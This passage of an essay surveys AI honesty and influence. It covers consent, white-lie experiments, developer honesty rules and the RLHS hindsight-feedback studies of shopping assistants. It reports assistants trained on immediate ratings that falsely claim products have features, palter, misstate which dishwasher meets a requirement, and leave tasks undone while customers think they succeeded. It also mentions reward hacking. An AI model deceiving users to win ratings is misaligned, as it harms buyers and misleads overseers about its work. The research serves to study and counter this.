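The law in Mohr's case avoids part of this problem by requiring a surgeon to get consent before he operates, when the operation can't yet have changed what the patient wants. The patient can still change her mind before then. Mohr went to hospital wanting surgery only on her right ear, but she believed her left ear was healthy. If Williams had woken her and explained what he had found, she could have made a new decision with better information.

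The way a surgeon asks for consent can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. A surgeon who knows this can get more signatures by quoting the survival rate, without changing the operation, so the number of patients who sign is no better a test of consent than the number who give thanks afterwards.

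Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter test for influence, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total for policy $\pi$ as judged by a person in state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, which seems right. But the piano lessons also fail, because at the start the boy would rather not have them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and concluded that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

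Kanwal and Tran agree that the test would often recommend inaction. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit how the systems do it. In their proposal, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to several constraints. One is inner coherence, which limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another is reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole interaction, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

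Neither constraint would protect Bob if the system made him a wholehearted believer. His wants and values would agree, and he would have no complaints at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and these limits would have to provide most of the protection in a case like his. They constrain how the system affects people, so designers would have to specify them separately from the person's approval. Their framework is a sketch, and it leaves open how to measure these things and how much change to allow.

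A designer could try to detect unwanted influence by comparing users with similar people who never used the system, like the untreated patients at the clinic, but this becomes difficult when a system affects a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work on individual users to populations, where people's surroundings and social connections also shape their values. If Bob's friends get their opinions from Bob, comparing him with them is no longer a good way to tell what he would have thought without the conspiracy theories.

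## White lies: what people condemn and what AI developers require

A white lie can please someone without changing what he wants, whereas Bob approved of the conspiracy theories only because the system had changed what he wanted. Suppose a man gives a dull speech at his sister's wedding and will never have to give another. The next day he asks a friend how it went, and she tells him it was lovely. He is happier for a week, nobody contradicts her, and no one is worse off.

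An act-consequentialist thinks she was right to lie. A rule-consequentialist asks what would happen if everyone accepted that kind lies are allowed. Praise would be worth less to people whose speeches were good, because they would know their friends might have praised a bad one too. But most of us grew up with something like this rule and still enjoy compliments, so the best set of rules might include it. Augustine and Kant condemned every lie. A more moderate believer in duties, who thinks lying is permissible when enough is at stake, would probably condemn this lie too, because a pleasant week isn't enough. Virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do, have to weigh honesty against kindness. They may say a good friend would look for something both true and kind to say.

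A record of outcomes would show only the man's good mood, so a system trained on it would learn to tell the lie. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what people object to in a lie. Experimenters have tried to find this out by paying people to lie.

### The price of a lie

Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) contrasted Augustine and Kant's strict view of lying with the usual assumption in economics that people care only about their own gain. In his game, a sender knew how two options would divide some money between himself and a receiver. He told the receiver that one of the options would earn her more, and she chose one without seeing the amounts. The sender gained if she believed a lie. A separate group faced the same amounts but chose the division themselves, so they didn't have to lie to get the larger share.

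| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Lied to get it | Took it when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied less often when the same gain for themselves cost the receiver more, so they cared about effects. But in every row, fewer people took the money when they had to lie to get it, which suggests that some of them were also averse to lying itself.

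The economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later offered a simpler reading, in which people could be of two kinds, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the share of people willing to take the result who would also lie for it. The shares are about 55%, 40% and 58%, which are similar enough to fit this reading. On this reading, a larger harm makes people less keen on the result but doesn't make them mind the lie more.

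Many later experiments used an even simpler task. Subjects roll a die in private, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenter can compare a whole group's reports with what honest reporting would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. In a typical study with a top payment of $1, honest reports would earn about 50 cents on average, and subjects took home 62 cents, so they gave up 38 of the 50 cents they could have gained by lying, or about three-quarters. The pattern held when the stakes were up to 500 times higher and when people repeated the task up to 50 times.

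Abeler and his colleagues then ran four tests, with more than 1,600 new subjects, to find out why people refrain from lying. In one test, subjects drew a high or a low prize from an urn and reported which they had got. When the proportion of high prizes rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed one rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying alone wouldn't explain this, but a wish to avoid suspicion could, because a claim to have drawn the high prize looks more suspicious when only one draw in ten is high. Subjects also lied less when a computer recorded their draw, even though the procedure was double-blind to reassure them that a lie would have no later consequences. Changing their beliefs about what other people reported had no significant effect.

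Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered survived testing, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest is weaker evidence for honesty's intrinsic value, because it concerns what an audience will think. It also gives the wedding guest little reason to tell the truth, since her friend suspects nothing. Lying in these studies also earned the liar money, usually at the experimenter's expense, so subjects might have seen it as a kind of theft.

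### Lies that benefit both sides

In their 2012 paper *White Lies*, Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy tested whether people object to lying as such, using a game in which a lie could benefit both players. The sender learned that a die had come up 2 and could report any number from 1 to 6 to the receiver, who then picked a number. If she picked 2, both players got $20. Otherwise, both got $30. She didn't know the payoffs, so a sender who expected her to believe him could earn each of them another $10 by lying. Economists call a lie that benefits both the liar and someone else a Pareto white lie. About 35% of the senders told the truth, and Erat and Gneezy concluded that these people had a pure aversion to lying.

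That conclusion assumes the truth-tellers expected the receiver to believe them. Let $q$ be the probability that she picks the number in the message. If the sender tells the truth, each player expects $30 - 10q$ dollars. If he lies, she can pick 2 only by ignoring him and then guessing it from the other five numbers, so each expects

$$30 - 10 \times \frac{1-q}{5} = 28 + 2q$$

Lying pays more only if $q$ is above one-sixth, so a sender who thinks the receiver will almost certainly distrust him does better by telling the truth.

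Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, repeated the game with 106 senders in Heidelberg and then asked them what they had expected. This time 32 of them (30%) told the truth, but 24 of those expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of the 24 said they had told the truth to get the highest payoff. Vanberg estimated that between 6% and 16% of the senders might have had a pure aversion to lying. Senders were not rewarded for answering the questionnaire accurately, but they would be more likely to hide a selfish motive than a principled one, so the true share could be even lower.

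Vanberg then ran two experiments in which senders could be more confident that the receiver would follow their message. In one, 36 students played in fixed pairs that the instructions called teams, and both players knew they would always earn the same amount. Sometimes they earned €12 for a correct guess and €6 for a wrong one, and sometimes the reverse. Senders expected their partner to follow the message in more than 90% of cases. They told the truth when a correct guess paid more, but when a wrong guess paid more, he found no evidence that anyone refused on principle to lie. In the other experiment, no sender told the truth when a wrong guess paid more.

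This is good evidence against the idea that many people follow Kant to the letter. Its implications for false compliments are less clear. A teammate who learns that you misreported a die roll to double her earnings will probably thank you, and would have agreed if you could have asked her first. The man at the wedding might be hurt to learn that his friend had humoured him, because he wanted to know what she really thought. Other experiments on mutually beneficial lies don't settle the matter either. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2020) reviews the evidence and finds it limited and varied in its conclusions.

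### Kind liars and two kinds of trust

In *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer had participants judge the character of players who lied or told the truth in economic games. Participants thought players who lied to help someone else were more moral than players who told the truth for selfish reasons. Since that comparison mixes honesty with selfishness, Levine and Schweitzer also used a game in which chance could separate what a player intended from what happened. Participants again judged helpful liars to be more moral. In a third study, participants' judgements depended on how a lie affected the person deceived, but not on how it affected the liar.

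*Prosocial Lies* (2015) measured trust with a game in which participants could pass money to another player, knowing that it would grow and that the other player would decide how much to return. Participants passed more to people who had told helpful lies, and those people's good intentions mattered far more than whether they had deceived anyone. But passing money tests whether participants think someone is kind. In another game, where participants had to choose between relying on a player's statement and checking it, helpful lies reduced trust.

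Both results make sense for the wedding guest. If her friend learned about the lie, he might be more willing to tell her his troubles but less willing to ask her about his next job application. A developer who measures "trust" therefore has to decide which kind to measure. Rewarding a system when users say they feel it cares about them could teach it to flatter them. Rewarding it when they rely on its answers without checking would favour honesty wherever they can notice a lie. Neither reward covers a lie that nobody notices, and the experiments didn't test that case, because participants judged lies they knew about.

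### The developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written honesty rules that are stricter than everyday manners. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its AI model Claude should think and behave. Many people find it acceptable to say they love a gift they dislike, but Anthropic uses this example to explain that Claude should not tell even white lies. Honesty is not one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the few rules Claude must never break whatever the argument, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

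The rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a dishonest character or argue a side in a debate. It also leaves some room for tact, because Claude can decline to give an opinion and can choose what to emphasize. If the man at the wedding asked Claude about his speech, it could praise the story about his sister's first bicycle, provided it thought the story was good, but it couldn't call the whole speech lovely.

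Anthropic gives several reasons. One is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust across many others. Another is that people will need to rely on what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable. Anthropic also treats honesty as a core part of the character it wants Claude to have. The first reason is the argument from trust, and as with rationed lies, it gives a system no reason to avoid lies that would leave trust intact. The appeal to character does, because an honest person doesn't work out how many lies she can get away with.

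OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* makes honesty a default. The assistant should not mislead users by stating something it knows to be false, such as a false compliment, or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI also tells the assistant to give people useful criticism when they want feedback on their work, and to avoid sycophancy because it erodes trust, which is a reason based on effects.

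Developers and users can explicitly override OpenAI's default. The override matters less when the user makes it. If the man asks an assistant for nothing but praise, he knows what he is getting, so the praise doesn't deceive him. But if a company builds a speech-coaching app and tells the assistant to praise everybody, its customers may not know, and the override then permits lying to people who haven't agreed to it.

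Both companies write these rules down rather than leaving their systems to discover them from long-run results. They can then train a model by comparing its answers with the rules. The remaining question is what a model learns from this training.

### Reasons before and after a decision

It would help if developers could ask a model why it acted as it did. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five people, who differed in age, gender, fitness and social status. Some prompts told the model to reason before deciding, and others told it to decide first and then explain.

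A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological (based on duties or rules), such as treating everyone equally. Models gave consequentialist reasons more often when they explained themselves afterwards (about 62% of reasons) than when they reasoned beforehand (about 53%). Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as mostly deontological, but by their own average it was close to balanced.

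Whether models reasoned before or after deciding also affected their decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. They gave fewer consequentialist reasons when they reasoned first, even though they saved more people. Samway and colleagues suspect that explanations given after a decision partly justify choices the models had already made on other grounds. A developer who rewards good explanations could therefore improve the explanations without changing the behaviour.

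The categories are rough. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological, but a consequentialist could also give priority to vulnerable people, and the scheme has no category for rule-consequentialist reasoning. None of the dilemmas involved lying. Still, if a model's stated reason for telling the truth is that honesty matters in itself, that statement alone is weak evidence that the model would also tell the truth when a lie was harmless.

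### One refusal, four theories

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, varied the moral theory behind a model's training and studied how its answers generalized. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be helpful, without any safety training. More than 90% of its answers to their harmful test requests were unsafe. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Three set out consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based ethics respectively, and the fourth described a subordinate assistant that takes its goals from humans.

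A larger model used each constitution's articles to criticize and rewrite harmful answers, and the small model trained on the rewrites. One request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. Using the consequentialist constitution, the larger model criticized the original advice because it would cause distress, lower productivity and break rules that help people trust one another, and its rewrite advised against the whole idea. A deontologist would also refuse, because the co-worker has rights that nobody may violate for the sake of someone's career.

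Each model trained on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The other half covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" ones. Even the worst narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original, so training on one kind of harm reduced others too. The virtue-based model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone.

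The researchers also asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics, such as that you should follow precise moral rules even when breaking them would cause less harm. Models trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological training had the opposite effect. This happened even in the narrow versions, which were trained only on refusals to help with harassment or crime. The virtue-based models also endorsed their own theory, but the original model already tended to endorse it. The subordinate models' answers matched their own theory less well.

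So models trained on much the same refusals can end up with different moral outlooks if the wording of the refusals reflects different reasons. If honesty works similarly, a model that learned to avoid harmful lies because of their effects may be more willing to tell harmless ones. Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test white lies, and agreeing with a statement about ethics is not the same as acting on it. The labels on their constitutions also don't show how each one treats honesty. The virtue-based constitution requires the assistant to present only information it judges accurate. The deontological one forbids murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocents but never mentions lying, so even the model trained on duties might have told the man his speech was lovely.

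### Should developers train for virtues?

*Aligning to Virtues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for training AI systems to have traits such as integrity and kindness instead of goals, fixed rules or obedience. It argues that virtues go further than rules. A rule against lying, for example, still allows someone to mislead people with true statements, but an honest person tries to make sure that others understand her correctly. Virtues should also be harder to argue away, since a consequentialist can talk himself into a white lie more easily than a person strongly committed to honesty can. If an AI system is similar, people who later try to retrain it for harmful purposes may find its honesty harder to remove.

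The essay concedes that virtues leave a system more discretion, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Readers raised the related worry that virtues are vague, since people may agree that kindness and duty are good but disagree about whom to be kind to and what duty requires.

A self-described consequentialist objected that an AI that is deeply committed to honesty but doesn't think carefully about consequences shouldn't be in charge of anything important. He argued that we want the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States, to keep planes from crashing, and that admirable character doesn't matter. Another reader answered that a powerful AI whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane. The consequentialist called this a strawman, since a sensible consequentialist also cares about people being able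 to travel. But a developer would still have to include everything that matters in such a system's objective, and an omission could be disastrous.

Another reader asked how anyone would choose the virtues in the first place, since picking the ones that lead to the best results would still depend on consequentialism. The reply in the discussion was to combine methods, including relying on the traditions that gave us our present virtues and doing some reasoning about effects. This resembles Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. A developer could choose honesty because honest systems do more good, and still want the system to be honest without making that calculation in each conversation.

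It matters how an AI system holds the virtue of honesty. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) treats virtues as "amortized ethical policies". In machine learning, to amortize a calculation is to do the demanding computation in advance and reuse the result. Such a virtue is close to what Rawls called a summary rule, and someone who regards honesty as a stored calculation has a reason to recalculate when a case looks unusual. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues instead that rational people and rational AIs should align their actions with practices, not direct them at final goals. On that view, honesty doesn't have to serve a further goal, which a lie might sometimes serve better.

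One critic in the LessWrong discussion doubted that reinforcement learning could produce any virtue, because it erodes a system's inclination to resist temptation. That is probably too strong in general, since a designer can reward honesty directly. It is more plausible where lies can also score as well as honest answers.

The consequentialist is right that an honest assistant still has to think about effects. It must decide whether to mention the speech, which parts to praise and whether criticism would help a man who will never give another. A rule against lying excludes some answers, and kindness can guide the choice among the rest. But sometimes every honest answer hurts. If the man asks, "Was it boring?", he will infer the answer even from a polite refusal to say. An assistant that follows Anthropic's rule should not say no if it thinks the speech was boring, even though that small lie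 would make him happier and harm nobody.

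## A shopping assistant rated after the purchase: feedback with hindsight

A false compliment about a speech may harm nobody, but a customer who hears that a television has 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, may spend a thousand dollars because of that claim. If the claim is false, she'll be unhappy once she gets the television home. A rating she gives at the end of the chat comes too early to reflect this.

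In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given straight after the conversation, and others on ratings given once the customer knew how the purchase had turned out. The assistants trained on the later ratings were more truthful. This result is the best experimental support for the claim that a system can learn honesty from outcomes.

### Whose prediction counts

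RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Its theory divides an encounter into two phases. In the interaction phase, which ends at time $k$, the customer talks to the assistant. In the acting phase, she decides what to do and lives with the results for another $N$ steps. Her utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t^H; \theta^H)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t^H$ is what she does and $\theta^H$ stands for her preferences. As in Card and Smith's formula, the sum leaves out the act itself, here the conversation, so a lie normally changes the total only by changing what she does next.

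When the conversation ends, nobody has observed $U$, so somebody has to predict it. Liang and colleagues distinguish two predictions:

$$\text{foresight value: } \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b^H}\left[EU(s_k, z^H)\right] \qquad \text{hindsight value: } \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W}\left[EU(s_k, z^H)\right]$$

Here $EU$ is expected utility and $z^H$ is the customer's state of mind after the chat, which determines what she buys. The foresight value uses her beliefs $b^H$ about the facts. The hindsight value uses the probabilities $P^W$ from a world model, a system that predicts what will happen. The assistant can change her beliefs by talking to her, so it can raise the foresight value without selling her a better television.

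Suppose the customer needs an 8K television and the one she likes isn't 8K. A purchase that meets her need is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant lies, she becomes 90% sure the television is 8K, so she expects buying it to be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

| Assistant's answer | Does she buy it? | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It isn't 8K" | No | 0 | 0 |
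| "It's 8K" | Yes | 0.8 | −1 |

Ratings that follow the foresight value reward the lie, and ratings that follow the hindsight value penalize it.

Developers can't easily have thousands of people buy bad televisions and then rate the assistant, so Liang and colleagues simulate the purchase and its result before asking for a rating. The facts in the simulation have to come from somewhere other than the conversation. If the world model's prompt included the assistant's claim that the television was 8K, the model might simulate a delighted owner. One way to prevent this is to leave the conversation out of the prompt. The assistant's words then still affect which television the customer buys, but not how well it suits her.

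The world model's prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to distort it, but the prediction still has to be roughly right. Suppose the world model assigns a 30% chance to the television being 8K. Falsely claiming that it is 8K is then worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, and the assistant can't raise the 30% by lying more convincingly. If a worse world model put the chance at 70%, the lie would be worth 0.4, and the assistant would learn to sell the wrong television.

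### A theorem about long horizons

Liang and colleagues also proved that hindsight becomes more accurate as the horizon gets longer. Let rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. If we compare two assistants by the utility they produce over $N$ steps, the result differs from the comparison over an unlimited future by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

This is the most the missing later steps could contribute. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible error is about 6.3 points after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. As the error shrinks, a Boltzmann-rational evaluator's choices approach those she would make with unlimited hindsight. If one result is better by 1 point and $\beta = 1$, she would pick it 73% of the time with unlimited hindsight, and between 71% and 75% of the time after 50 steps.

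This comes close to a proof of the long-run reply, but it leaves two gaps. The theorem treats the customer's preferences $\theta^H$ as fixed, so it doesn't cover approval that the act itself produces, as in Bob's case. And a longer horizon adds later rewards to the sum without changing what counts as a reward. If $r$ gives no weight to having been deceived, the evaluator's choices approach a standard that gives it no weight either.

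### Training the assistants

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with ten categories of each, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every scenario the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the table of features, so the customer had to ask about them. Sometimes the table left a feature unspecified, and an honest assistant had to say it didn't know.

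The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the results. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, made a choice after each conversation, and then picked the store that had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice and kept another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

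They scored each purchase with a formula:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item doesn't meet the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of an item that does}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

The best score is 1, for the cheapest item that meets the requirement. Paying twice as much as necessary scores 0.5.

In the shopping simulations, training on immediate feedback raised ratings but lowered utility. The Llama-2 assistant ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Its customers nearly always left the chat delighted, but most had bought something they couldn't use. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Liang and colleagues also used the small assistant's own model to simulate the results. Its simulations were less accurate, but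 utility still reached 0.12, which supports the theory that independence matters more than perfect prediction.

These figures come from PPO, a method in which the assistant keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead, did less damage with immediate feedback, leaving utility at −0.51. An assistant that can keep searching for higher-scoring answers apparently finds more ways to please customers without helping them.

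Using a model as the customer is a weakness, although Liang and colleagues checked it against people. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, the model preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Its instructions may also have introduced a process value, because when Liang and colleagues asked it for a rating from 1 to 5, they listed misleading information as a reason to give the lowest score. Their prompt for comparing stores was more neutral, since they asked only which service was more satisfactory.

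### Two hundred customers

The human study used two versions of Llama-3, one for each kind of feedback. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online, half for each version, and gave each person one shopping task with a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

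| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the chat, participants rated the two assistants about equally, even though one was much worse. Among people who used the hindsight assistant, those who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases. Among users of the other assistant, these first ratings were not significantly related to how good the purchases were.

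The differences are large, but the "long run" in this study was very short. Participants typically finished in under five minutes, didn't spend their own money and were shopping to meet an assigned requirement. The researchers told every buyer whether the item was suitable, but in an ordinary shop, a buyer might never find out that a laptop's processor was a generation older than promised.

In everyday life, people also have to notice the result themselves. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot's answer, then to rate it again after a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking. Over two weeks, eight participants reconsidered 71 conversations. When they changed their trust rating for an answer, they usually lowered it, often after checking other sources. The direction agrees with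 Liang and colleagues' results, but eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, and nobody trained a model on the new ratings.

Learning the result may also help less after a persuasive conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants got either hints or a full conversation from an AI adviser. With feedback, their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%. When an unhelpful adviser could talk to them, the rate at which it persuaded them fell from 61% to 42%, a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. An evaluator in RLHS also has the conversation before she learns the result, so an assistant's charm may still raise its rating slightly.

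### Truthfulness outside the shop

Liang and colleagues next gave their models standard tests unrelated to shopping. The results below are from TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. Its sycophancy test measures how much a model changes its answers to suit the user's stated preferences, and one of its privacy tests prompts the model for people's email addresses.

| Test | Original Llama-3 | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
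|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusals to reveal an email address (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Addresses correctly revealed (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The hindsight model also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The change in sycophancy is small. The privacy result is more surprising, since whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks has nothing to do with email addresses. Perhaps the model learned a general tendency to be careful, like the models in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments, or drew on the human writing it was trained on.

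This is encouraging for the long-run reply, because honesty learned from purchases carried over to questions that didn't involve a purchase. But a model does well on these tests by giving correct answers or withholding private information. None of the tests includes a case where a false answer would help the user, so they can't show whether the model would lie in one.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what immediate feedback had taught the assistants. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. The researchers took the cheapest item in each shopping scenario and varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. When the table didn't specify the feature, the original Llama-3 claimed the item had it 20.9% of the time. After training on immediate ratings, it did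 so 84.5% of the time. When the table showed that the item lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Tests suggested that the models' internal estimates of the facts hadn't become much less accurate, but that their answers mostly no longer reflected those estimates.

The follow-up also estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed the buyer. After the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, lowered the buyer's utility by 0.89 points. Empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" had no significant effect. Feedback based on purchases would strongly discourage paltering but barely discourage the other two, because it penalizes misleading language only when the buyer ends up worse off.

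### Two televisions

A lie can also lead to a better purchase. As an example, which Liang and colleagues did not test, suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has two, one for 100 dollars and one for 200. He prefers the look of the more expensive one and would buy it if he knew it was 8K. The assistant can tell him that it is 8K, or falsely say that it isn't.

| Assistant's answer | What he buys | Utility |
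|---|---|---|
| "Both are 8K" | The 200-dollar television | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| "Only the cheaper one is 8K" | The 100-dollar television | 100/100 = 1 |

An assistant that maximizes this utility learns to lie. Following the customer for ten years wouldn't change that if both televisions lasted equally well.

A fair criticism of the formula is that it leaves out how much he likes the more expensive television, and a better formula might favour telling him the truth. But suppose he would stop noticing the television's looks within a week and miss the 100 dollars for months. The lie then leaves him better off even if we count everything he enjoys, but many people would still object that the choice was his to make, the same objection Anna Mohr's surgeon faced.

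A good adviser might also persuade the customer to buy the cheaper television honestly, by saying that both are 8K and that the more expensive one isn't worth the money. If he takes this advice with probability $p$, the expected utility is $p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p$. If he believes the lie with probability $q$ and otherwise buys the more expensive television, the expected utility is $0.5 + 0.5q$. Lying therefore has the higher expected utility whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. Customers usually believe a specification they can't check but often ignore advice about taste, so lying will tend to score higher.

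Suppose there is a 10% chance that he finds out about the lie, and that his anger and lost trust would then subtract $L$ points. The lie's expected value is $1 - 0.1L$, which is less than 0.5 only if $L$ is more than 5. On this scale, he loses only 1 point by buying a television he can't use.

Assistants in the experiments had few chances to benefit from such a lie. Customers often wanted the cheapest item that met their requirement, and a customer like that will buy the 100-dollar television after an honest answer. In these cases an assistant pursuing honesty would act the same way as one pursuing utility, so we can't tell which goal the assistant has learned.

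### What the buyer finds out

Whether hindsight feedback would discourage the lie about the televisions depends on what the evaluator learns. Liang and colleagues used two versions. With partial hindsight, she gets limited information about the result, which in the human study was only whether the item met the requirement. With full hindsight, which they call oracle hindsight, she gets all the available information, so she can also compare the item with the ones she didn't buy.

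Under partial hindsight, the customer learns that his television is 8K, as the assistant promised. He got what he needed at a good price, so he gives a high rating. The assistant's false statement was about the other television, and he learns nothing about that one.

One of Liang and colleagues' examples has the same structure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two models had adjustable racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the statement was also false. By their formula the purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, so the customer did worse than she would have with the cheaper model. She wouldn't have known, because her dishwasher did have adjustable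 racks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices or lie about them.

In the human study, people who bought nothing got no new information. If the assistant had wrongly told someone that nothing in the shop was suitable, she would have missed a good purchase, but her second rating couldn't have reflected that.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives a more extreme example of customers who can't see what happened. Small language models handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers and trained each night on the conversations customers seemed happy with. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they didn't know whether the model had changed their booking. One asked it to cancel all his flights, thanked it warmly and left, although it hadn't completed the task. Failures of this kind made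 up 80% of the conversations the models learned from. The larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It still fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from real successes, so the misplaced thanks can't explain the whole decline.

More information would have helped these customers judge the outcome. It would also have helped the woman with the dishwasher, because full hindsight would have shown her that she paid 180 dollars too much. She could then have given a low rating simply because she could have made a better purchase.

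### When the evaluator sees the lie

The man with the cheaper television, in contrast, made the best purchase available according to the formula, so knowing the truth would not have raised his score. Full hindsight would show him that the 200-dollar television was also 8K, and he might remember that the assistant had denied it. If he then lowers his rating, he is judging how the assistant got him to buy the television, and his feedback contains a process value.

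He might have an instrumental reason for the low rating, such as not wanting to rely on a dishonest assistant next time. The training signal is the same whether he cares about honesty for its own sake or only for this reason. In both cases, the assistant gets a low rating because he compared its words with the facts and disliked what he found.

He might also decide that he doesn't mind. Participants in Levine and Schweitzer's experiments thought well of helpful liars, and this lie saved him 100 dollars. If 100 customers see everything and 60 of them prefer the assistant that lied, the fitted reward will be higher for lying. Full hindsight can reveal a lie, but the evaluators' values determine whether the assistant loses points for it.

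Experimenters could measure this by changing what people know about advice without changing the advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study in which participants talk to a manipulative AI agent and rate its advice, then learn that it had a hidden incentive and rate the same advice again. A lower second rating could mean that they object to the manipulation, or that they now suspect the advice was bad. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would also have to convince some participants that the advice had been good, as it was for the man with the television.

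Larger models may behave differently from the ones in these experiments. An early version of *RLHS* appeared at a workshop in 2024, and the conference version, from July 2026, still uses Llama-2 and Llama-3 as the assistants. A more capable assistant might give better honest advice, which would raise $p$ in the television example. It might also be better at working out which lies lead to good purchases, or at producing results that merely look good to the evaluator, a form of reward hacking.

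A more capable world model would simulate the man's happiness with his cheaper television more accurately, which would make the reward for the lie more reliable. To penalize the lie, a developer needs to compare the assistant's answer with the table of features, which was available before the man bought anything.

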